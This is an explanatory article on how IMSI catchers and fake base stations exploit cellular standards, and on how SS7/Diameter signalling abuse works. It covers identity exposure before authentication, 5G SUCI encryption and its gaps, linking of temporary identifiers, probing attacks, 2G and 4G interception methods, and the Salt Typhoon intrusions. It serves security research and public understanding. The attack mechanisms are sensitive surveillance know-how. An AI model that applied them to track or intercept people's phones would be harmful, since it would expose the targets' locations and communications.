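# IMSI Catchers and Cellular Interception Near Sensitive Sites

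## How a phone chooses and trusts a cell tower

An IMSI catcher is a radio device that collects the identities of nearby mobile phones, usually by posing as a cell tower. It is also called a cell-site simulator or, after one product, a Stingray. IMSI stands for International Mobile Subscriber Identity, the permanent number on a SIM card that identifies a subscriber to mobile networks. "Fake base station" is a broader term for any unauthorized transmitter that imitates a network's tower, whether to collect identities, send fraudulent texts or cut phones off.

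IMSI catchers exploit the way a phone joins a network. 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile standards, has made this procedure more secure with each generation, from 2G (also called GSM) through 3G and 4G (LTE) to 5G. But phone makers build handsets to work with older networks too, so a weakness in an old generation can remain exploitable for decades after a newer one arrives.

### The network and the numbers

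A mobile network consists of base stations and a core network. Base stations, the equipment on masts and rooftops, handle the radio link with phones. The core network holds the subscriber database, checks who may connect, assigns temporary identifiers and routes traffic. The 2017 *Guide to LTE Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the two are usually in different places. A fake base station has to imitate a real one, plus just enough of the core network to exchange a few messages with a phone.

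A separate chip in the phone, called the baseband processor, runs the radio link with its own operating system, so it can answer a tower without anything appearing on the screen. The SIM is a small tamper-resistant computer that stores the IMSI and a secret key. The operator holds the only other copy of that key, and neither copy is supposed to leave where it is stored.

An IMSI has up to 15 digits. The first three give the country, the next two or three give the operator, and the rest identify the subscriber. Even when the subscriber is unknown, the IMSI reveals which country and operator issued the SIM, which could make a foreign visitor's phone stand out. The handset has its own number, the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), which stays the same when the owner changes SIMs.

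Neither number contains a name, so the danger comes from linking it to one. 3GPP's report on 4G security, *Rationale and track of security decisions in Long Term Evolved (LTE) RAN* (2009), describes the case of someone who collects IMSIs at an airport. Once that person connects an IMSI to its owner, every past and future sighting of it shows where the owner was.

Networks try to limit how often a phone sends its IMSI by giving it a temporary identifier (a TMSI or GUTI) to send instead. They should change this identifier regularly. 5G calls the permanent number the SUPI and adds an encrypted form, the SUCI, for when a temporary identifier can't be used.

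### From power-on to an encrypted connection

When someone switches on a 4G phone, it only listens at first. Every tower continually broadcasts its operator, area, cell number, and rules for ranking the cells around it. The phone looks for its own operator, or a partner if it is abroad, and chooses a cell with a good enough signal. 4G and 5G towers do not sign these broadcasts, so the phone cannot tell a genuine one from a careful copy.

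Next the phone asks the tower for a radio connection and sends a registration request, which the tower passes to the core. If the phone has a temporary identifier from an earlier session, it identifies itself with that. If it has none, as on a SIM's first connection, it sends the IMSI unencrypted. If the core can't match the temporary identifier to a subscriber, it asks for the IMSI and the phone supplies it.

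Now the network knows whose key it needs, and authentication can begin:

1. The operator's database combines the subscriber's secret key with a fresh random number and a running sequence number. It produces a token and an expected answer.
2. The core sends the random number and the token to the phone, and keeps the expected answer.
3. The SIM does the same calculation with its own copy of the key. If the token checks out, it must have come from someone with access to that key, and the sequence number guards against an old token sent again.
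4. The SIM sends back its answer. If it equals the expected one, the network accepts the SIM.

Both sides can now derive the same session keys without sending them over the air. As NIST points out, the exchange authenticates the SIM, not the person or the handset. It also authenticates the operator's core network but not the tower in between, which matters for attacks that relay messages.

The network then sends a command that selects the algorithms and switches protection on. After that, signalling messages carry a cryptographic check that exposes forgeries, and the operator may encrypt them too. Under 3GPP's 4G security specification, a phone should reveal its IMEI only after this step, except in some emergency connections. The core also issues a new temporary identifier, ideally encrypted. Phones don't show users these steps. 3GPP specified an indicator for whether the radio link is encrypted,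 but NIST reported that few phone operating systems had implemented it.

The phone then spends most of its time idle, choosing for itself which tower to listen to, a process called cell reselection. During a call or data session, the network makes the choice, using signal measurements that the phone reports, and orders a handover. An idle phone relies on unauthenticated broadcasts, which an attacker can exploit by making a fake cell look like the better choice. *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles et al., 2026) describes this reliance as a trade of security for battery life and network capacity.

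### The gap before authentication

Until the network has proved that it is genuine and switched on protection, a phone acts on messages that could have come from anyone. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017), a survey of attacks and their causes, states that a phone in this state "fully obeys the network", genuine or not.

The standards restrict what a network can order before its messages are protected. For signalling between the phone and the core network, 4G allows seven kinds of unprotected message, including a request for the IMSI, a request to authenticate, and several kinds of refusal. NIST describes phones that, after receiving a forged refusal, stop trying to connect to any 4G network until the owner restarts them.

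3GPP's *24.501 v20.0.0*, the current signalling specification for standalone 5G (5G with its own core network), also lists seven, but an unprotected identity request may now ask only for the encrypted SUCI. The radio setup messages sent before authentication are still exposed. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) tested commercial phones by sending them altered versions of those messages, looking for crashes and failed connections rather than leaked data.

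An IMSI catcher on 4G works in the gap before mutual authentication. It doesn't have the subscriber's key, so it would fail authentication, but it can request the IMSI first and then end the connection.

The oldest reason the designers left the gap open is that the network can't look up the secret key a subscriber shares with the operator until it knows who the subscriber is. The key therefore can't protect that first identification. 3GPP's engineers gave this explanation in 2009 for why a 3G phone can't refuse a request for its IMSI in plain text.

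Roaming and ordinary breakdowns give networks more reasons to ask a phone for its IMSI. A phone that arrives in a new area presents a temporary identifier issued by another part of the network. If the new network can't reach the old one to find out whose it is, it has to ask the phone. 3GPP's *Subscriber identity confidentiality*, part of the 2G standard, also lets a network demand the IMSI after a problem such as a software failure, and acknowledges that this is "a breach in the provision of the service". A 3GPP draft for 3G from 2000 acknowledged the same problem and included a way to avoid it, but 4G phones still send the IMSI on request. A false network can always claim to have lost the temporary identifier, as the 2009 report observed, and the phone can't check whether that is true.

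A phone with no usable SIM may still need to call an ambulance, but it has no shared key for authentication. The 4G specification therefore allows emergency calls without encryption or integrity protection when authentication fails, and lets operators offer this where regulators require it.

Refusals are unprotected for a different reason. An overloaded network must be able to turn phones away quickly to keep serving those already connected. 3GPP's *Study on 5G security enhancements against False Base Stations (FBS)* (2023) calls this a deliberate choice based on risk analysis. It adds that timers let phones recover, and that forged refusals would normally reach one or a few phones in a cell. This is a sensible way for an operator with millions of customers to weigh the risk, but it is less reassuring for someone whose phone is being targeted.

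The designers seem to have left the IMSI exposed more because of the effort needed to protect it than because they had no alternative. The 2009 report discussed encrypting the subscriber's part of the IMSI with a public key, which a phone can do before it has authenticated anyone. The difficulty was getting trustworthy keys onto phones. The report also considered one-time pseudonyms but described them as impractical because they would have required changes to SIMs. 4G used neither method, but 5G later adopted public-key encryption.

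Authenticating the towers' broadcasts is harder because every phone in range must be able to read them, including phones visiting from other countries. The 2023 study lists the obstacles: managing keys across operators and national rules, keeping clocks synchronized, and limiting how much signalling an idle phone must do. Phone makers and operators also gain only modestly if the main threat is loss of service, as 3GPP's engineers thought in 2009. Ericsson (2022), the Swedish network equipment maker, reported that an earlier round of this work had ended without agreement on any of the proposed solutions, although 3GPP did separately adopt protection for the message in which a phone lists its radio capabilities.

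### How the generations compare

Khan wrote in a 2017 doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway that 2G authenticates only the phone, while 3G and 4G authenticate both the phone and the network but still disclose the IMSI. 5G has two rows in the table because non-standalone 5G adds 5G radio to a network that still uses 4G signalling, and so lacks 5G's identity concealment.

| Generation | Does the phone authenticate the network? | Does the phone conceal its permanent identity? | Does the network encrypt traffic? |
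|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | No | No; it sends the IMSI in clear on request | Optional, and some of the ciphers are broken |
| 3G | Yes | No; same weakness | Available; NIST knew of no significant weakness in the ciphers in 2017 |
| 4G | Yes | No; same weakness | Operator's choice; 3GPP recommends it |
| Non-standalone 5G | Yes, through the 4G core | No; same weakness | Operator's choice, as in 4G |
| Standalone 5G | Yes | Yes, as a SUCI, if the operator has enabled it | Operator's choice |

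A "yes" in the first column applies only after authentication finishes. Until then, a phone on any of these networks can't verify the tower it's communicating with.

A phone also gets only the protection of the network it is using. A 5G phone that moves to a 4G cell goes back to 4G's rules on identity, whether it moved because of poor coverage or because someone forced a downgrade to an older, weaker generation. 3GPP's engineers warned in 2009 that a single badly secured network puts at risk the phones on every other network in its coverage area.

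### Listening and impersonating

IMSI catchers collect identities over the air in two ways. A passive catcher, in Ericsson's definition, only eavesdrops on radio traffic in a cell. An active one impersonates the network, gets phones to connect and requests their identities.

A passive receiver transmits nothing, so a detector has no signal to find. But phones normally send temporary identifiers, so the listener must wait for a phone to send its IMSI, for instance when it first connects or after a network has lost track of it. If the network is slow to change the temporary identifier, the listener can still follow a phone without knowing whose it is. With the right equipment, the listener can also read any traffic the operator has left unencrypted.

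The 2009 report noted that an active device can repeat its request each time the phone goes idle, whereas an eavesdropper has to wait for an unexpected disclosure. But the active device must transmit, and detectors look for its signals and odd requests. The 2017 survey found that, among published attacks on the unprotected messages, active ones vastly outnumbered those that relied on listening. That count doesn't measure how much quiet listening goes on in the field.

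Police use these devices to locate phones and to list the phones in an area. According to *Rayhunter* (2026), a briefing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, the devices often locate a phone more precisely than phone company records do, and police don't need the company's help to use them. Intelligence services also use them. *Devilray* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a commercial model sold to police and intelligence services for $50,000, and cites prices from about $10,000 for portable units to more than $1 million for large systems. Fraudsters use a variant called an SMS blaster, which sends scam texts directly to nearby phones.

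It is hard to establish how often anyone uses IMSI catchers because police departments resist releasing their logs and manufacturers won't explain how their products work. EFF, which gives volunteers free software for detecting the devices, reported in April 2026 that it had found some evidence of active ones but none of their use at protests in the United States.

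## What 5G hides and what it still reveals

On standalone 5G, an IMSI catcher that requests a phone's identity should get just a SUCI, which only the subscriber's own operator can decrypt.

### How a phone makes a SUCI

The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in its core network and puts the public one on the SIM cards it issues. Someone who learns the public key cannot use it to decrypt anything. The encryption method is the Elliptic Curve Integrated Encryption Scheme (Preuß Mattsson and Nakarmi, 2021, *Nori*). It uses a fixed public point *G* on an elliptic curve. The operator's private key is a number *k*, and its public key is the point *K = kG*.

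1. The phone picks a new random number *r* and computes *R = rG*. Nobody can feasibly work back from *R* to *r*.
2. It computes a shared secret, *S = rK*.
3. From *S* it derives one key to encrypt the subscriber's digits and another to make a check value that exposes tampering.
4. It sends *R*, the encrypted digits and the check value.
5. The operator computes *kR*. This equals *S*, because both are *rkG*, so the operator can decrypt the digits.

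Each SUCI looks different because the phone generates a new random number, *r*, each time. An eavesdropper who records two SUCIs can't tell whether they came from the same phone. Without *r*, a phone would always send the same encrypted string, which could be used to track it as well as the IMSI can. Anyone with the public key could also encrypt all ten billion possible ten-digit subscriber numbers and look for a match.

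The SUCI encrypts only the last nine or ten digits and leaves the country and operator codes readable, so a foreign SIM can still be recognized as foreign. 5G also permits name-style identifiers, which a private network might use. Encryption doesn't hide their length, so someone with an unusually long or short name could be recognizable. According to Ericsson, 3GPP has since recommended that operators pad these identifiers or make them all the same length.

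A SUCI also does not protect the subscriber from whoever holds the operator's private key. Erni, Kotuliak and colleagues (2026) point out in *5Gone* that a state with access to that key could decrypt the SUCIs it had collected. That would include old recordings, because decrypting them requires only the private key.

### The null scheme

The standard also permits a "null scheme", which does not encrypt the IMSI. The phone's message is still formatted as a SUCI, but anyone who receives it can read the IMSI. *Security and Protocol Exploit Analysis of the 5G Specifications* (2018) lists three situations in which a phone uses the null scheme: an emergency session without authentication, a home operator that has chosen it, and a SIM on which the operator has put no public key. The last could affect someone who has kept the same SIM through several phones.

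Operators were slow to turn encryption on. Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks*, said they were the first to show a SUCI in a real 5G network. Several studies from those years found that standalone networks mostly used the null scheme. The most recent measurements show improvement.

### What 5G-Shark found on commercial networks

In September 2026, Lasierra and colleagues published tests with 5G-Shark, a fake base station that draws in idle phones by appearing to be a preferable cell. They started with six phones and one modem module, and imitated three commercial operators, which they called A, B and C. They dropped one phone, a OnePlus 8, because it couldn't join even their laboratory's standalone network.

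All three operators ran non-standalone 5G in the area. Each of the six remaining devices sent its IMSI in plain text on all three networks, as expected from that design.

Only Operators A and B offered standalone 5G, and only three devices could use it: a Google Pixel 8, a Samsung Galaxy S23 and the modem module. The others, including an iPhone 13 Pro, didn't support the frequency bands that these operators used, so their owners would have had 5G phones with no identity protection. The three that did connect concealed their identities on both networks, except that the Galaxy S23 sent its IMSI in plain text when it used a SIM card from 2010 on Operator A's network.

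Lasierra and colleagues conclude that operators are closing the gap that earlier studies found. That is reasonable for the two networks they tested, but a sample of three devices can't show how many old SIMs without a key are still in use, which would determine how common the exception is.

The researchers used only their own devices, so the results don't show how many strangers' phones a fake base station would collect. Operator B's standalone network gave its own cells the highest priority, so the fake cell had no advantage, and the researchers had to weaken the real signal by hand with shielding such as aluminium foil. For Operator B, the experiment therefore shows what a phone reveals once it has joined the fake cell, but not how readily it would join.

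### Following a phone by its temporary identifier

Hiding a phone's permanent identifier achieves less if its temporary identifier can be used to recognise the phone. The 5G standard specifies occasions for replacing the temporary identifier, but leaves the frequency to equipment makers and operators. Some networks hardly replaced it at all. Slides from a 2021 talk at the Black Hat security conference show the same temporary identifier on 25 June and 6 July.

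Replacing a temporary identifier frequently doesn't help much if the next one is predictable. Lasierra and colleagues made their devices register repeatedly and collected 3,742 temporary identifiers. The part they studied has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, but each operator used only 16 to 25 percent of them. They measured the median step between consecutive values for the same subscriber, and counted two consecutive registrations as linkable if their values differed by no more than 1 percent of the full 32-bit range.

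| Network | Identifiers collected | Part of the number space used | Median step, as a share of the part used | Linkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A, standalone | 1,422 | 17.2% | 0.04% | 96% |
| Operator A, non-standalone | 130 | 16.5% | 0.11% | 84% |
| Operator B, standalone | 628 | 23.2% | 2.74% | about 50% |
| Operator B, non-standalone | 564 | 19.2% | 0.03% | 90% |
| Operator C, non-standalone | 998 | 24.7% | 29.05% | 7% |

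If an operator picked numbers at random, the median step would be about 29 percent of the range. Two random points on a line of length 1 lie within a distance *d* of each other with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)², which is one half when *d* is 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29. Operator C's median step is almost exactly that. Its 7 percent is also close to what chance would produce, because a window of 1 percent of the whole space is 4 percent of the range that Operator C uses, and the same formula gives an 8 percent chance of landing inside it.

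Operator A's numbers, and Operator B's on non-standalone 5G, advanced almost in sequence. In these cases, 84 to 96 percent of consecutive registrations could be linked.

The non-standalone figures are more reliable because the researchers had each phone's IMSI and so knew which numbers belonged to the same subscriber. On standalone 5G they had only SUCIs, which look new each time, so they reconstructed each subscriber's sequence by assigning every number to the nearest existing track. Part of the 96 percent therefore comes from the method itself, because closeness both defines a track and counts as success.

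How often the number changes also depends on the phone. On non-standalone 5G, the Pixel 8 received a new number in about 90 percent of registrations and the Galaxy S23 in about 55 percent. When the number stays the same, an observer doesn't need to predict the next one.

### How a crowd weakens the link

"Linkable" here means only that a phone's next number falls close to its last one. An observer may still be unable to pick that phone out from others with close numbers, depending on how many other phones are nearby.

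Suppose that 1,000 other phones are in range, with numbers spread evenly over the 17.2 percent of the space that Operator A used on standalone 5G. An observer who has seen the target's last number searches for the next one within 1 percent of the space on either side. The target's next number is very probably in that window, but the window covers 2 percent of the space, so it also contains the numbers of about 116 other phones (1,000 × 2 ÷ 17.2).

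A narrower window works better. Operator A's median step on standalone 5G was 0.006 percent of the whole space, and a window of plus or minus that size contains about 0.7 strangers on average (1,000 × 0.012 ÷ 17.2). But because 0.006 percent is the median, the target's next number falls outside the window about half the time. An average of 0.7 strangers also means that the window contains at least one about half the time.

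The observer does much better in a small group. With 20 other phones in range, the wide window includes two or three of them and the narrow one almost never includes any. An observer outside a house, or outside an office late in the evening, would have a good chance of following one phone from one registration to the next.

Mistakes also add up over time. If each link were right 96 percent of the time, a chain of ten would be entirely right about 66 percent of the time. At 84 percent per link, it would be entirely right about 17 percent of the time. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *A cheap fake base station can still track 5G subscribers* that chaining the links amounts to following the phone. That holds for a few phones over a short time, but it's much less certain in a crowd.

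These figures could be higher or lower in real conditions. Phones that register at about the same time might receive neighbouring numbers, which would make them harder to tell apart at a busy entrance than if the numbers were spread evenly. But a phone also sends a list of the security algorithms it supports, which could help distinguish phone models. 5G-Shark forced registrations in quick succession. A phone left alone may register less often, and its number could change more between registrations.

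### Recognizing a subscriber who is already known

An observer looking for a particular person can test whether an unknown phone belongs to that person without decrypting its SUCI. 3GPP calls this "probing", as opposed to "catching". According to *5G SUCI-Catchers* (Chlosta, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021), 3GPP introduced the SUCI only to stop catching.

Probing works because an authentication challenge is valid for only one SIM. If an attacker obtains a challenge that the network made for the target and sends it to an unknown phone, the phone accepts it only if it holds the target's SIM. *The 5G-AKA Authentication Protocol Privacy* (2018) describes how an attack on 3G also works on 5G. A phone that receives an old challenge returns one error if the challenge was meant for it and a different error if it was meant for someone else. Encrypting the error messages would prevent this attack.

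Hiding which error a phone gives wouldn't stop an attack that uses a captured SUCI. Nothing in a SUCI shows when the phone made it, so the network accepts an old one and issues a fresh challenge for its owner. *Privacy-preserving authentication for military 5G networks* (2025) explains that the attacker then needs to know only whether the phone accepted the challenge. Chlosta and colleagues add that hiding the type of reply wouldn't help either, since the attacker can see whether the connection continues. *Active Attack Resilience in 5G* (2025) notes that an attacker can also learn something about the sequence number that guards against old challenges, which can indicate how often the subscriber has connected.

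The attacker first needs either a SUCI from the target or the target's IMSI, which anyone can encrypt using the operator's public key. A 4G IMSI catcher can supply the IMSI, so one encounter with it can undermine the target's protection on 5G.

Chlosta and colleagues built a working version in a laboratory and tested a phone against 500 known identities in 60 seconds. Commercial networks would be slower because they limit how quickly they issue challenges. The researchers measured three operators' limits on 4G, because 5G networks hadn't yet introduced SUCI protection, and estimated that checking one phone would take 9 to 20 seconds against 10 people and 7.5 to 16 minutes against 500. This makes the method poor for listing everyone at a demonstration but practical for checking whether a particular person is at home.

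3GPP considers probing less powerful than catching. That is probably right for an ordinary subscriber, but someone watching a particular building may already have a short list of names.

Erni and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can capture a SUCI and later recognize its owner without a fake base station. Their equipment transmits over the phone's messages to the genuine tower, so its signal has to be stronger than the phone's, not the tower's. The attack worked on all seven phone models they tried. They tested six on a live operator's network, with the operator's permission and using their own phones. The seventh wouldn't join the public standalone network, so they tested it in the laboratory.

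The method disrupts phones that don't match. When the researchers tested phones against someone else's SUCI, five of the seven models dropped from 5G to 4G, one lost all mobile service for more than 17 hours, until the researchers ended the test, and one stayed on 5G. Probing many phones in an office this way would probably cause a noticeable number of connection problems.

### Flaws in the standard and operators' choices

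Even if every operator followed the 5G standard perfectly, a phone would still answer identity requests and obey certain refusals from a network it hasn't authenticated, and the network would still accept old SUCIs.

The refusals matter because they can remove the SUCI altogether. Lasierra and colleagues sent a Galaxy S23 a range of forged refusals, imitating both standalone operators. Most pushed the phone down to 4G signalling, which the researchers class as a limitation of the standard. A few left it on 3G without data service. Others made it retry endlessly or froze the modem until someone reset the connection. The standard doesn't prescribe the retry loop or the freeze, and both occurred with each operator, which suggests that the fault lies in the phone's modem software.

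Operators, however, choose whether to use the null scheme, how to generate temporary identifiers and how fast to issue challenges. They can already prevent the linking, as Operator C does by using random numbers. They can also partly defend against a flaw in the standard by limiting the rate of challenges, which doesn't stop probing but makes it slow for long lists.

Two cases are harder to classify. Lasierra and colleagues attribute the old SIM's plain-text IMSI to the device and the SIM's setup, not to network policy. But the operator issued the SIM and only the operator can put its key there, so this looks like the operator's responsibility too. The researchers also class the exposure on non-standalone 5G as a design limitation, which it is, but operators decide how long to keep running those networks.

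### How far operators have deployed standalone 5G

Most 5G operators haven't yet moved to standalone 5G. In August 2026, 98 of the 360 operators with commercial 5G had launched it, at least in a limited form, according to *Public Networks & Operators* (2026) from GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers. Ericsson's November count was similar, at almost 100 of 390, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*.

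A launch may cover only part of a country, so usage is a better guide than launches to what a phone is likely to connect to. Ookla, which runs Speedtest, found that 17.6 percent of 5G speed tests worldwide ran on standalone networks in the last quarter of 2025, up from 16.2 percent a year earlier (Computer Weekly, *Global 5G standalone dynamic shifts from coverage to capability*). The share varies widely by country. Most of the figures below come from ISPreview, and the one for China comes from IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro*.

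| Place | Share of 5G speed tests on standalone networks, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 80.9% |
| Singapore | 38.9% |
| United States | 31.6% |
| Austria | 8.7% |
| Spain | 8.3% |
| United Kingdom | 7% |
| Europe as a whole | 2.8% |

In the United States, the share of 5G tests run on standalone networks had risen from 23.4 percent a year earlier, but more than two thirds still ran on non-standalone networks. Europe's standalone share had more than doubled but was still very small.

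These percentages probably overstate how many connections have a concealed identity. They come from people who chose to run a speed test, and a standalone connection doesn't prove that the operator has enabled the SUCI. The percentages also leave out phones on 4G and older networks.

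## When calls, messages and data can be intercepted

Collecting a phone's identity doesn't give anyone access to its calls. A phone reveals its identity before authentication, while calls, texts and data come afterwards and are normally encrypted. News reports often confuse identity collection with interception, describing a device that may only have listed the phones in a street as one that listened to conversations.

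*Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025), a study of the 4G link in Teslas, distinguishes equipment that collects a device's identifiers without full registration from fake base stations that get the device to attach. *A Lightweight Post-Quantum Authentication Framework for 5G Base Station Bootstrapping* (2026) lists 21 multi-step attacks, in eight categories, that start with a fake 5G base station. They include exposing identities, draining batteries, sending false public warnings and cutting off service, but not reading calls or messages. The closest is the downgrade attack, which moves a phone to an older network generation where calls and messages can be read.

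The commercial device that Oh and colleagues examined collects IMSIs by default. Its operator can then use a captured IMSI to estimate how far away the phone is, downgrade it to 2G or send it texts.

### Why 2G allows interception

Because a 2G phone doesn't authenticate the network, a fake tower can send any random number as a challenge and ignore the answer. The network also decides whether to encrypt, so the fake tower can tell the phone to leave encryption off and receive speech and texts unencrypted. To keep the owner from noticing, the attacker passes the call on to the real telephone system over a separate connection. The simplest version of this attack works only for outgoing calls, because the real network can't reach the phone to deliver incoming ones.

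Encryption on a genuine 2G network doesn't guarantee privacy either. The two original ciphers were A5/1 and A5/2, a deliberately weaker version for export. In 2003 Barkan, Biham and Keller showed, in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, that a personal computer could find an A5/2 key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation. Phones used the same key with either cipher, so breaking A5/2 also exposed traffic encrypted with A5/1. The industry then removed A5/2 from new phones. At the end of 2009, a group around the cryptographer Karsten Nohl published precomputed tables that made it practical to break A5/1 with modest equipment, without transmitting anything. Newer 2G ciphers resist this attack, but a fake tower doesn't have to use them.

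A modern phone prefers 4G or 5G, so the attacker first has to move it to an older network. A fake 4G cell can do this before authentication by sending a forged refusal or redirection. The device that Oh and colleagues examined has two radio channels, so it can run a 4G cell on one and send phones to a 2G cell on the other. It can also send them to 3G, which is useful when their owners have switched off 2G. Phones on 3G authenticate the network, though, so moving a phone there does not by itself expose its calls.

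Operators in many countries have closed their 2G networks, but a fake cell supplies its own, so it can still downgrade a phone that accepts 2G connections.

### What a fake tower can read on 4G and 5G

A phone sends no calls, texts or browsing data through a fake 4G or 5G tower because the tower fails authentication, though one exception is an unauthenticated emergency call. According to the Tesla study, fallback procedures and faulty software can still let a device connect without authorization or accept weak settings. An attacker would have to find a device with such a fault.

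The fake tower can instead relay messages between the phone and a genuine tower, and authentication succeeds because the real core network is at the other end. The attacker still can't read the encrypted traffic, but can measure its volume and timing, block it, or try to alter it. *Integrity Under Siege* (2025) describes an attacker in this position who intercepts the phone's DNS queries, which look up a website's numerical address, and returns the address of a phishing site. HTTPS, the encryption that most websites use, largely prevents this because the browser checks the site's certificate. But some traffic is still unencrypted, and some people ignore the browser's warning.

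### Attacks on 4G data and voice

Rupprecht, Kohls, Holz and Pöpper published three attacks on 4G in 2019 and 2020. The first two were possible because 4G encrypts users' data but normally adds no check value that would expose tampering.

To encrypt a message *m*, 4G combines it with a secret keystream *k*, a string of bits as long as the message. The result is *c = m ⊕ k*, where ⊕ flips each bit of *m* that lines up with a 1 in *k*. Applying *k* again restores the message. Someone who knows *m* but not *k* can replace the message with a different one, *m′*, by sending *c ⊕ m ⊕ m′*, which decrypts to *m′*.

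*Breaking LTE on Layer Two* (2019) demonstrates an attack that redirects DNS queries sent over LTE. The attacker knows the address of the operator's DNS server, so a relay close to the phone can change that part of each encrypted query and send it to the attacker's server. That server then directs the phone to a false website. The attack requires a website that doesn't properly enforce HTTPS.

*IMP4GT* (2020) combined the same omission with the way phones automatically send back some of the data they receive, which let an attacker decrypt and insert internet traffic, and pose as the subscriber to a website or as a website to the subscriber. It didn't break the encryption that apps and websites add themselves. To fix this, 3GPP requires 5G phones to support check values on user data at full speed, but operators decide whether to turn them on. 4G networks generally run without them.

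The third attack was on voice calls. *Call Me Maybe* (2020) describes base stations that used the same keystream for two calls made in quick succession. The attacker records the target's call, rings the target soon after it ends, and records that call too. The two encrypted recordings are *c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k* and *c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k*, so combining them cancels the keystream *k* and leaves *m₁ ⊕ m₂*. Because the attacker knows everything said in the second call (*m₂*), they can recover the first (*m₁*). The method needs a receiver in the same cell, a target who answers, and a second conversation as long as the part of the first that the attacker wants.

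The researchers tested 15 base stations in Germany and found that 12 reused keystreams. The 4G standard already prohibited this, so manufacturers could fix the fault with a software update, which they issued after the researchers reported it. An unpatched base station could still be vulnerable, but the fault never exposed 4G calls in general.

### Reaching a phone through SS7 and Diameter

Operators exchange messages so that calls and texts can reach subscribers abroad. 2G and 3G networks use a set of protocols called Signaling System 7 (SS7) for this, and 4G and most 5G networks use a newer protocol called Diameter. Someone who can send messages into this system can attempt interception without equipment near the target.

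*Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains why these networks accept false messages. SS7's designers built it for a closed group of trusted operators, so it doesn't verify senders, protect messages from alteration or encrypt them. Diameter supports all three protections, but operators have largely failed to turn them on. More than a thousand operators are connected, and some lease access to companies that offer services such as bulk texting. A surveillance firm can buy access from one of these companies, and its queries then look like they come from an ordinary operator.

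To locate someone, an attacker asks the home network which subscriber identity belongs to a phone number, then asks which cell is serving that subscriber. To intercept texts, the attacker falsely reports that the subscriber is roaming on a network the attacker controls, and the home network delivers the texts there. The SUCI doesn't prevent this, because it protects the subscriber identity only on the radio link and the query starts from a phone number.

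IMSI catchers and signalling abuse complement each other. An IMSI catcher lists the phones around a building, including those of people the attacker has never heard of, while signalling abuse finds a person whose number the attacker already has, wherever that person is.

Miller and Lange reconstruct an attempt on 25 November 2024 to locate a subscriber in the Middle East, whom the operator described as a well-known company executive. The attempt lasted almost four hours, and the messages carried the identities of eleven operators in nine countries. The operator's firewall blocked the first two queries, a further round over SS7 failed, and so did 25 attempts over Diameter. The sender then went back to SS7, paused for two hours and tried Diameter again.

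The researchers link the same sender to more than 500 location-tracking attempts since November 2022. In 22 of the 24 entries they published from its history, the sender was trying to find a location. Security software classed the other two, both from 26 September 2023, as attempts to intercept communications. In those two, the sender requested a subscriber's authentication data from a home operator. With that data, a fake tower could pass the check that normally stops it on 4G and obtain the session keys. The entries show that the requests were made, but not that any interception followed.

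Miller and Lange think the sender was probably a commercial surveillance company working for government clients, but CyberScoop reported that they couldn't establish which vendors ran the campaigns or who was behind them. The researchers also caution that an operator whose identity appears in the messages may not have been involved.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2018) told Senator Ron Wyden that it had received reports that "nefarious actors may have exploited" SS7 to target Americans' communications. Kevin Briggs, a telecommunications adviser at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, went further in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies. According to 404 Media, he gave specific examples and called them "just the tip of the proverbial iceberg". Briggs seems to have filed without CISA's approval, so the filing is an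 informed official's testimony, not a formal finding by the agency.

### Salt Typhoon and the latest official findings

An intruder inside a mobile operator's systems doesn't need to make phones connect to a fake cell tower. Citizen Lab's *Finding You* (2023) describes the information that mobile networks hold as "one of the most current and comprehensive dossiers of our life".

The best-known case is the hacking campaign by Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major US telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including then-candidate Donald Trump. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total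 at hundreds of companies, probably including many besides the major US providers. T-Mobile largely escaped; its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system in a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and physically cut its cable.

The hackers took far more metadata than content. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some information about court-ordered law enforcement requests, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. An IMSI catcher on one street couldn't have collected call records on that scale.

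The link between Salt Typhoon and SS7 seems small, although news coverage often mentions them together. Two former US officials, speaking anonymously, told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7 to get into the networks, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

The most recent official document on SS7 and Diameter is a report that CISA commissioned from outside experts in 2022 and then withheld for four years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, requested it in 2024, sued in 2025 and published a redacted copy on 19 November 2026. According to Gallagher, the report describes "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks and warns that attackers can easily compromise them from anywhere in the world. In a passage EPIC quotes, the report calls illegally obtained data, combined with malicious access to US networks, "the largest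 threat vector" for those who protect subscribers.

CISA told Nextgov/FCW that the findings rest on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s (*Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report*, 2025). SS7's design does have vulnerabilities that old, but they are not obsolete, since Miller and Lange recorded tracking attempts as late as March 2025.

Wyden argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that the hackers didn't get in through SS7. Broad standards might have helped, but fixing SS7 alone probably wouldn't have. In November 2025 the FCC voted to withdraw cybersecurity requirements it had introduced after the hacks.

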